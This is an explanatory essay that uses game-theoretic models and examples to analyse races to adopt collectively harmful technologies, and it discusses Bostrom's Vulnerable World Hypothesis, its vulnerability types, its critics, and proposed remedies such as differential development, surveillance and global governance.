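# Races to Adopt Technologies That Harm Everyone, and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

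## What makes a technology collectively self-defeating

Some technologies benefit each person, firm or state that adopts them, but leave all of them worse off once most have done so. Large passenger vehicles are a possible example. Between 1980 and 1998, heavier vehicles, mostly light trucks, sport utility vehicles and vans, rose from 21 to 37 per cent of registered vehicles in the United States, according to *The Effect of Heavy Vehicles on Traffic Safety*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Buyers saw them as protection, and heavy vehicles do protect their occupants, but they also endanger the people they hit. In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, Michelle White (2004) estimated that for each million light trucks that replace cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year. White's 2002 working paper estimated that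 the harm to others was two and a half times the gain to the trucks' occupants.

Economists call a harm or benefit that an action has for someone other than the actor an externality. White argued that no traffic law or institution made drivers of heavy vehicles take account of their externalities. But an externality alone does not make a technology self-defeating. A factory that pollutes a river harms the villages downstream while its owner prospers. Truck buyers, however, also face the danger they impose, because they share the road with other truck buyers.

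A technology is collectively self-defeating when each actor gains by adopting it, whatever the others do, but all of them are worse off if everyone adopts it than if no one does. White's figures suggest that heavy vehicles come close to this, but don't quite prove it. Some of those killed were pedestrians, who got no benefit from driving a truck, and the estimates cover the effect of adding trucks to a mixed fleet rather than the difference between an all-truck fleet and an all-car one.

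The idea goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) whether a theory about how to act could fail on its own terms. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. His main target was the theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself. In one of his examples, each commuter travels faster by driving, but if all drive, each goes slower than if all had taken the bus. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, explains that direct self-defeat results from actually doing what the theory recommends, and indirect self-defeat from trying or wanting to. The commuters' self-defeat is direct, since they follow the theory without error. Parfit wrote about theories, so applying his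 term to a technology extends it, but only slightly, because driving is what self-interest recommends to each commuter.

### Dangerous, predatory and mistaken technologies

A technology can be extremely dangerous without being self-defeating in this sense. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers whether some level of technology would devastate civilization by default. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Almost nobody would want to use one, but the few who did would still destroy cities. The danger in that world comes from how many people have access to the weapon. Changing the incentives of ordinary people would not help, because they already have no incentive to use it.

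Other technologies harm only outsiders. Bostrom notes that the European inventions that enabled ocean travel and the projection of force were a catastrophe for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The Europeans who adopted these inventions had no collective reason to wish they had never been invented.

Mistakes are harder to separate out. In Bostrom's clean example, a physics experiment destroys the planet even though everyone involved, after full consultation, believed it was safe. Perfect coordination would not have helped, because the group would still have gone ahead. He contrasts this with a variation on the first nuclear test, in which physicists calculate a 1 per cent chance that the explosion will ignite the atmosphere and know that ten more years of study would settle the question. They would presumably want all of humanity to wait, but might still test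 for fear that Germany would not. The catastrophe would be an accident in both cases, but only the actors in the second would have waited if they could have bound one another to do so.

### A two-actor example

Suppose two actors, A and B, each decide once whether to adopt a technology, without seeing the other's decision. Each adoption gives the adopter a benefit of 3 and does 2 units of harm to each actor, including the adopter. The units are arbitrary, and the harm can be an expected value, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 counts as 2. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

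| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A adopts** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B abstains, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by abstaining. If B adopts, A gets −1 by adopting and −2 by abstaining. Adopting is better for A either way, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others choose. B's position is identical, so both adopt, and both end at −1 when they could have had 0. Neither can do better by giving the technology up alone, because that actor would drop from −1 to −2. Joint adoption is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only their own, and it is the only one in this game. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting (here, adopting) is dominant although all actors prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

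The result is an adoption trap, in which the actors keep using a technology they would prefer nobody had. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) applies much the same idea to social media.

If the harm rises from 2 to 4, a lone adopter gets 3 − 4 = −1 and leaves the other at −4. If both adopt, each gets 3 − 8 = −5. Each now does better by abstaining, whatever the other does. Neither therefore adopts the more destructive technology, even though both would adopt the milder one.

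Suppose each of two actors gains *b* from adopting, and each adoption does harm *c* to both. Adopting is dominant when *b* > *c*, because an adopter gains *b* and bears *c* from its own adoption whatever the other does. If both adopt, each gets *b* − 2*c*, which is negative when *c* > *b*/2. With a benefit of 3, adoption is therefore collectively self-defeating for any harm between 1.5 and 3. Below 1.5, both actors adopt and are better off. The lower limit falls as the number of actors grows, since each then bears a smaller share of the harm it does. The upper limit applies to the harm the actors expect, so if the true harm is 4 but they believe it is 2, they adopt and each gets −5.

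Parfit thought that two parties seldom face a true prisoner's dilemma in practice, because the dilemma requires that neither party's choice affects the other's. Rivals meet repeatedly, and an actor who abstains today may lead the other to abstain tomorrow. Neither choice is then certain to be better for the actor making it, so adoption is no longer dominant. Among thousands of drivers or fishermen, the condition does hold, because one person's choice affects almost nobody else's. A handful of nations or corporations falls in between. Parfit thought such groups often face a situation that resembles a prisoner's dilemma but lacks its central feature.

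### When assurance is enough

A small change to the payoffs produces a different game. Suppose the technology is mainly useful as a defence against the other side's copy of it. It is still worth 3 to an actor whose rival has it, but only 1.5 to an actor whose rival does not. A lone adopter now gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the other three payoffs stay the same. Each actor does better to abstain if its rival abstains (0 rather than −0.5) and to adopt if its rival adopts (−1 rather than −2). This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, mutual abstention and mutual adoption, and both actors are better off in the first.

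The economist Amartya Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, introduced the distinction between the many-person prisoner's dilemma, which he called the isolation paradox, and the assurance problem, as part of an argument about how much a society should save. In the restatement by Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, cooperation in the assurance problem is the best reply only when everyone else cooperates, which is hard to achieve in a large group. Parfit's definition makes the same distinction. Two actors who both abstain in an assurance game are each doing what is best for themselves, so self-interest is compatible with the good outcome but does not guarantee it.

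That failure can be harmful. With the payoffs above, an actor does better to adopt if it thinks the chance that the other will adopt is above one third. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that a much smaller doubt can lead to an arms race. In their model, there is a slight chance that a rival will arm whatever happens. Some actors who would rather not arm do so in case they face such a rival. Knowing this, more peaceful actors arm to guard against them, and the same reasoning then leads still more peaceful actors to arm. Under certain conditions the only equilibrium is an arms race with probability one, even though almost every possible pair of rivals would prefer that neither arm.

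A simpler version of the model shows how much fear adds to the chance of arming. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives each side a private cost of arming, a gain from arming when the other has not, and a loss from being caught unarmed. A side whose cost is below the gain arms whatever the other does (greed, in the paper's terms), and one whose cost lies between the gain and the loss arms only out of fear. If the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 2, as in the assurance game above, and the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3, each side has a one in six chance of being greedy. The paper's formula puts the total chance that a side arms at one in three, half of it from fear alone. If the highest possible cost is below 2, so that neither side would ever stay unarmed against an armed rival, both sides always arm.

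Talk can break this spiral, even though everyone wants the rival to disarm and would say whatever brings that about. In both papers, this works because the fairly tough types, who care most about knowing what the other side will do, send a hawkish message. They accept a greater risk of facing an armed rival in return for certainty. That leaves many peaceable types and a few very tough ones in disguise sending the dovish message, so the peaceable can risk trusting it. When the very tough are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

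In a prisoner's dilemma, no message can make abstaining the better choice. Even if A believes B's promise to abstain, or an inspector certifies that B has abstained, A still gains 1 by adopting. Baliga and Sjöström find that communication helps when a dominant reason to attack is unlikely, but not when both sides are known to have one. They add that a large advantage from striking first makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely to be the right description. In that case, the payoffs have to change. In the two-actor example, a penalty of more than 1 on any adopter is enough to make abstention dominant. Parfit's remedies range from making the selfish choice impossible, through rewards and penalties, to changing what people care about. Penalties depend on verification, because nobody can punish an adoption that nobody detects, but verification alone doesn't change the incentive to adopt.

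Even in races driven by fear, inspection can provoke an attack. *The Hobbesian Trap* includes a model of a small state facing a strong one that may be greedy, in which case it attacks if the small state is unarmed, or fearful, in which case it attacks if the small state is armed. Ambiguity about the small state's weapons can deter both types. Forced inspection removes that ambiguity, so whatever the inspectors find gives one type a reason to attack. This result depends on real doubt about the strong state's motives. If the small state knows that its opponent is merely afraid, it gains by letting inspectors confirm that it is unarmed.

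### Developing, deploying, adopting and racing

Developing a technology means doing the research and building a working version. Deploying it means putting it into service or releasing it to others, and adopting it means taking it up for one's own use. A state may do all three with a new weapon, whereas a car maker develops and deploys cars and its customers adopt them. Any of these steps can cause harm. With heavy vehicles, the harm comes from use. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives the example of cyberweapons that the United States government built and criminal groups then stole and used, so development alone put people at risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competing states, focuses on deployment before anyone has learned how to limit the risks.

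Whether the actors face a prisoner's dilemma also depends on the step they are taking. Parfit accepted that secret weapons research between the United States and the Soviet Union might be a true prisoner's dilemma, since each had to choose without knowing what the other had done. He doubted that the same reasoning applied to production and deployment, which each side could see and respond to. He also doubted that a lead in research alone would let either side dictate to the other.

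A trap need not be a race. In the first two-actor example, adopting is worth 1 more than abstaining whatever the other actor does, so neither has a reason to hurry just because the other does. In a race, actors gain by being earlier or further ahead than their rivals. Suppose that whoever adopts first takes 1 from the other, in customers or territory, and that a tie transfers nothing. Either side can adopt sooner by skipping tests, which lowers its own payoff by 0.5. If B takes its time, A gains 0.5 by hurrying, and if B hurries, A loses 0.5 by hurrying but 1 by not hurrying. The same is true for B, so both hurry and tie. Each ends up 0.5 worse off than if neither had hurried, in addition to losing 1 from adoption itself.

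If there is no prize for being first but there is still a penalty for being last, the choice of speed becomes an assurance game, in which A hurries only if it expects B to. Reassurance can therefore help in a race driven by fear of falling behind in a way that it can't in a race for a prize, though most real contests probably contain some of each. A race can also be about size as well as time. White describes American drivers who replaced their cars with sport utility vehicles and light trucks, and then replaced those with larger ones.

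The evidence on such technologies comes in several forms, none of which can replace the others. A thought experiment can show that a ruinous technology is possible in principle, but not how likely it is. Formal models establish which payoffs produce a trap or a race, but researchers still have to find out whether real actors have those payoffs. Experiments provide evidence of actual choices, usually made by volunteers for modest sums. Historical cases have the stakes that experiments lack, but they are few, differ in many ways, and all come from a world that survived. The present conduct of AI developers bears most directly on a race now under way, but it is also the hardest evidence to interpret, because a company's public statement about slowing down may itself be a competitive tactic.

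## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known thought experiments about ruinous technology come from Bostrom's 2019 paper. He pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

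The worry that technology could destroy civilization predates Bostrom's urn metaphor. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes a 1978 passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan considers why no aliens have visited. Some of Sagan's colleagues were tempted to conclude that technical civilizations always destroy themselves, but he thought such despair premature. Bostrom published a paper on existential risks in 2002. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, quote its definition of them as risks that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and credit Bostrom's early papers with founding the field. When a draft of the 2019 paper appeared, a reader in the online discussion *the vulnerable world hypothesis by bostrom* asked how it related to *Handling destructive technology*, a blog post by the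 AI researcher Paul Christiano that seemed to anticipate some of its ideas. Nielsen knows of many such predecessors but of no earlier in-depth analysis.

### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses that last term for the present world order and defines it by three features.

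- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Murder, for example, persists in well-run states.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
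- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power, status, comfort and convenience. A few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies. He argues that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

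Bostrom also describes a stronger version, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. A world that lost a fifth of its people and recovered would satisfy the ordinary hypothesis but not this one. The stronger version raises a dispute about values because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that this puts a sustainable and equitable future of a billion years without major technological progress in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. The ordinary version mostly avoids this dispute, since people who disagree about the far future can still agree on a count of deaths.

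Bostrom treats the truth of either version as an open question. He says only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis also does not imply that civilization is doomed. Much stronger policing and global governance could still protect it, and some vulnerabilities may end without them. For example, the danger from an easily made bomb begins when someone discovers how to make it, and ends if protection becomes affordable or people lose the ability to make the bomb.

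### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough.

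In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could not have contained the secret. If he kept his reasons to himself, few colleagues would have agreed to stop publishing, and if he explained them, he would have spread the idea. If the United States had closed its university physics departments, the students and professors shut out would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason, as would scientists abroad. Governments might have been willing to confiscate glass and batteries after a few cities were destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

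Bostrom classes this as a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people no punishment would deter, makes devastation extremely likely. They would act as individuals or small groups, motivated by ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. A few hundred of them, each destroying one city, could cause the devastation without coordinating.

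The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions in a year, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. Some groups have had such ambitions. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

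Bostrom suggests that halving the residual might cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Because nobody knows how destructive the next such weapon would be, he treats the number of attackers needed to destroy civilization as about equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. Halving the residual saves civilization only if that number lies between half the original residual and all of it. If the possible numbers span four orders of magnitude, the chance of that is log₁₀ 2 divided by 4, or about 7.5 per cent.

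People can enter and leave the residual, however. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, compares it to the richest 1 per cent, whose membership changes every year, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of it. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional example can make this path to mass murder believable, but it isn't evidence of how many real people have followed it. If Ćirković is right, a policy could enlarge or shrink the residual, so the one-in-a-million figure is not a constant of human nature.

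In the real world, cities are protected from easy nukes mainly because fissile material is hard to get. Energy isn't what makes bombs expensive, since Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that, given the plutonium, the rest of a crude bomb was easy to come by. Nielsen attributes the difficulty of getting fissile material partly to luck, since nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium powder Taylor had in mind, and partly to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which controls its distribution.

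### Disasters from ordinary motives

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, so enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. Submarines were especially important because neither side was thought able to find all of the other's. Bostrom imagines the same two governments in a world where submarines are easy to track, missile launches are very hard to detect, and nuclear weapons are so fragile that one explosion destroys other weapons over a wide area. The side that struck first would destroy the other and survive more or less intact. Either government might attack only because it feared that the other was about to.

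Part of this may have been closer to reality than planners believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a time in the Cold War when the navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. States could also have a reason to strike a rival they did not fear, if some new manufacturing or energy technology made land and raw materials so much more valuable that conquest would be profitable.

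In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly damaging because it benefits them, and the combined effect devastates civilization. No single actor needs the power to cause that devastation alone. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so the world faces warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. People drive cars and heat houses for the same reasons they do now. Bostrom also considers cheaper and more abundant fossil fuels, costlier clean energy, and a delay in which gases build up harmlessly before temperatures rise sharply.

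Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of annual income, but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He thinks an *X* below 1 per cent might well be enough to tempt half the world. His evidence is how little most people give to global charity. This evidence is indirect, and he allows that people may sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

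In the two-actor example given earlier, a harm of 4 to each actor was enough to stop either from adopting a technology worth 3. With Type-2 vulnerabilities, ordinary self-interest can still lead actors to ruin the world they live in, because most of the damage each actor causes falls on others. In the "worse global warming" scenario, each driver bears only a minute part of the damage from their own driving, so driving can remain worthwhile for them even when the total damage is enormous. In the "safe first strike" scenario, the victim bears most of the damage.

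Races to adopt harmful technologies therefore belong to Types 2a and 2b, depending on whether a few powerful actors or a great many weak ones are competing. The disaster requires only ordinary states, firms and consumers. Bostrom notes that if only one in a million of those able to launch a first strike would do it, a handful of nuclear powers would not be very alarming, whereas in a Type-1 case the danger comes from those rare actors. A race between states could still create a Type-1 vulnerability if the weapon they developed later became cheap and simple enough for anyone to use. Most collectively self-defeating technologies do far too little harm to meet Bostrom's threshold for a black ball. Heavy vehicles, for example, kill thousands of people but do not threaten civilization.

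### Accidents and the Castle Bravo case

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion, confirmed this. The written report, which Bostrom cites in a 1946 version, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But it also described the argument as complex and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommended further work.

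American scientists did miscalculate the yield of a later bomb, tested in 1954 as Castle Bravo. They predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute. Lithium-7 contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about Trinity. He imagines a world, "Castle Bravissimo", in which life on Earth would have ended in 1945 because a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and this was as easy to overlook as the role of lithium-7.

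Bostrom counts the version described earlier, with a known 1 per cent risk, as a Type-2a vulnerability, because the physicists would have gone ahead with the test only for fear of Germany. Nobody intends the explosion to end the world, but the competition gives each side a reason to accept the risk. The case looks like a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology with a hidden risk inadvertently devastates civilization, but Bostrom restricts that type to bad luck, in which even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead.

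A small calculation shows how strong that reason can be. If the rival is certain to test, holding back leaves it with the only bomb and does not lower the 1 per cent risk, because the atmosphere either can ignite or cannot. Now suppose that the rival might wait, and that extinction counts as a loss of 1,000, a rival's monopoly as a loss of 100, and one's own monopoly as worth nothing. The expected loss from testing is 10. The expected loss from waiting is about 110 if the rival tests and zero if it waits too. Testing is then the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will test is above about 9 per cent.

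With these numbers the two sides are in an assurance game, and each would wait if it were confident that the other would. If each side valued its own monopoly at more than 10, it would do better to test even if its rival were certain to wait, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The physicists' fear of Germany might have been misplaced. Bostrom cites Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, whose account suggests that Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler and that the possibility may have dampened Hitler's interest in the bomb. Bostrom adds that a race to build machine superintelligence could create a real vulnerability of this kind, in which a leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

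Bostrom's cleaner example of Type-0 is "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that destroys the planet by starting a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter. The scientists and their funders act because they want the knowledge. Published analyses put the chance of such an outcome as negligible, so the disaster would almost certainly require a hidden flaw in those analyses, like the one in the Castle Bravo calculation. Even here Bostrom finds traces of rivalry. Nations compete for prestige in physics, and those who allocate the money may care more about satisfying curiosity than the public who provide it do.

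### Is the hypothesis too easy to satisfy?

Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to cover scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes as well as machines. An ideology that led to the death of a sixth of humanity could therefore be a black ball. This breadth makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because almost any catastrophe that people cause has some idea or technique behind it. Critics therefore need to do more than rule out a cheap superweapon.

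*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Bostrom's definition of technology is broad enough to include ideas about coordination, so the urn also contains remedies. A better way to verify treaties would count as an invention, and it might help civilization leave the semi-anarchic condition. Continued development could therefore bring about the exit that the hypothesis says is needed. The hypothesis could still be true, but its truth alone would not be an argument for less technology.

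Several critics reject the picture of separate balls with fixed colours. The essay notes that if each draw were independent, no invention could reduce the danger from another. A commenter in the forum discussion suggested that drawing a white ball can lighten those still in the urn, citing medical advances that have lowered the risk of a man-made pandemic. Nielsen makes a similar point about fire, which is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. Whether an invention is ruinous depends on what else a civilization has when the invention arrives. Bostrom largely accepts this. He writes that later protective technologies can close a vulnerability, and he suggests adding elastic bands between the balls in the metaphor. The objection weakens the metaphor more than the hypothesis, which refers to a "set of capabilities" rather than a single invention.

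Ćirković goes further and argues that the phrase "technological development continues" is ambiguous, so the conclusion does not strictly follow. Development might continue at random, or people might steer it around the dangers. A civilization that identified the black balls in advance and avoided them could keep inventing without being devastated. Bostrom could reply that keeping every laboratory in the world away from a profitable discovery would require strong global governance, so steering development would mean exiting the default condition. That reply is plausible for a discovery that many people want to make, but weaker for one that hardly anybody has a reason to pursue.

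It also shows the difficulty with "sufficiently exits". Bostrom says that the exit required depends on the vulnerability, and that the world is stabilized when the change is enough to prevent a catastrophe. On this reading, no outcome counts against the hypothesis, because a defender can say that civilization exited sufficiently if it survives a dangerous technology and insufficiently if the technology devastates it.

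Bostrom's informal statement of the hypothesis is easier to test against evidence, because it says that civilization will almost certainly be destroyed without "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented" policing or governance. If a civilization kept a potentially devastating technology under control for a long time with ordinary police, treaties and markets, that would be evidence against the statement. The Montreal Protocol, which Bostrom cites as a success against ozone depletion, is a small example in which states solved a global problem with an ordinary treaty. It is only weak evidence against the hypothesis as a whole, because such treaties might still fail on a harder problem.

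Bostrom's definition also sets no period within which devastation must become extremely likely. If a technology creates a 1 per cent chance of devastation each year, the chance is about 63 per cent over a century and above 99 per cent over five centuries. Whether such a world is vulnerable therefore depends on the period chosen.

Even with these terms settled, the hypothesis would be hard to test directly. It holds that the dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point", so their absence so far cannot refute it. *Enlightenment Values* calls it statistically undecidable until someone draws a black ball or the urn is empty. Nielsen observes that even if a cheap invention wiped everyone out, that would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He also warns against treating simple denial of the hypothesis as the only alternative. Under his rival "Friendly World Hypothesis",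 civilization is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if it stays semi-anarchic. He sees a continuum of positions between the two hypotheses.

Learning about particular dangers can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide normally smothers flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so someone who understood the chemistry might set the whole surface alight with a spark and a little oxygen. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but if the chemistry holds, a civilization could exist for a very long time without suspecting that it had a simple means of destroying itself.

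Thought experiments like these are evidence against complacency, but their writers choose the physical facts that produce the disaster, and changing one of those facts may change many others. Bostrom acknowledges this problem in his own climate example. The atmosphere held about 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period, compared with about 410 when he wrote, and on a planet as sensitive to the gas as the one he imagines, complex life, including the people who burn fossil fuels, might never have evolved. He suggests a more realistic version in which chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases that also trap heat, are useful on a far larger scale and have a delayed effect on the climate.

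## Proposed ways to make a vulnerable world safe, and the objections

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks that the first two would protect against only some vulnerabilities, and that the last two together would be enough for most. Critics reply that policing and world government on that scale are dangerous in themselves, and that he gives up on milder measures too soon.

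### Restricting technology

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development. Because he defines technology broadly, a halt would have to stop almost all invention everywhere, which would cause the permanent stagnation he wants to avoid. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that unless a totalitarian power enforces a slowdown, whoever cheats most will get ahead. He grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but doubts that such restraint can last forever.

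Narrower restrictions look more promising. Laser isotope separation, for example, might let people enrich uranium with less energy or in a smaller plant, which would weaken the main barrier to making a nuclear bomb. Bostrom would discourage research on it, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. Such measures can delay some Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which mass destruction becomes too easy, but only while the ingredients are scarce, so they would not have stopped people from making Bostrom's hypothetical bomb out of glass, metal and a battery.

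Bostrom proposed a more general principle in 2002, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. It can help even if every possible technology will eventually arrive. Suppose a weapon arrives in year 10 and the defence against it in year 15, and the chance of devastation is 5 per cent in each unprotected year. The total risk is then about 23 per cent. If people delay the weapon by two years and bring the defence forward by two, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk falls to 5 per cent. Scientists sometimes say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that a delay of even a month could matter, and that if their work made no difference to the timing, it would be wasted effort.

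The plain urn metaphor leaves no room for this principle, because nobody can choose to draw the protective balls first if every colour is a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore suggests giving the balls textures that are correlated with their colours, so that inventors get a clue before they draw. He also replaces the single hand in the urn with a crowd of prospectors competing for gold, glory and citations. This makes it difficult to act on the clues, because a suspicious ball that one prospector lets go is left for the next. Good timing also can't solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

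### Changing motives

For Type-1 vulnerabilities, almost everyone's motives would have to change, since a few hundred bombers, or a single person with the right pathogen, could be enough to cause devastation. Bostrom sees a useful exception when a technique is new and works only in specialized laboratories, because screening the staff could keep it from destructive people for a few years. Changing motives is more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities, in which powerful actors have incentives to cause devastation, because there are fewer minds to change. For example, the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

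In the Type-2b example, a harmful act saves each person a fraction *X* of annual income, and *T* is the saving at which half of humanity would commit the act. Bostrom imagines a dramatic rise in altruism that doubles *T* from 1 to 2 per cent. This helps only if *X* is between 1 and 2 per cent, because civilization was already safe below that range and still falls above it.

The value of that extra altruism depends on how large *X* is likely to be. If *X* is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 0.01 to 100 per cent of income, doubling *T* saves civilization in about 7.5 per cent of cases, and a tenfold rise saves it in 25 per cent. Governments could instead reduce *X* by taxing the harmful act, and they probably know more about raising taxes than about raising altruism. Bostrom adds that slightly kinder people might also support stronger institutions, in which case the indirect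 benefit could be larger than the direct one.

### Preventive policing and the High-tech Panopticon

Since punishment cannot deter the apocalyptic residual, Bostrom considers how to intercept them. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways people could use such a system.

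Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. Covering eight billion people would then cost $1.12 trillion a year, so his claim holds if world GDP is above $112 trillion. The $140 is a possible future price, not an estimate of today's cost. Bostrom thinks the system could plausibly pay for itself by reducing crime and the cost of courts, prisons and ordinary police.

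Accuracy may be a greater obstacle than cost. Suppose the residual's 8,000 members each try to destroy a city, and the system stops 99 per cent of them. The other 80 would succeed, which would be horrific but probably would not devastate civilization. If each member were instead trying to release a pathogen that could kill billions, stopping 99 per cent would be useless. To keep the chance of any release to about 1 per cent, the system could miss no more than one attempt in 800,000. To miss so few, a state would have to act on weak suspicions. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

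Type-2b vulnerabilities seldom require such close watching. Dangerous emissions take a long time to build up, so governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape. Bostrom grants that stronger policing could make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse. The bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would increase the danger if there were no reliable way to settle international disputes. He therefore argues that policing has to come with global governance.

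### Global governance

Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the problem of a safe first strike trivial to solve. A global institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect them as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state cheated. In a Type-2b case, it could make every state cut its emissions. In a Type-1 case, it could make every state police its own citizens, even where the constitution protects privacy, because one unwatched country could be the source of a pathogen that kills billions elsewhere.

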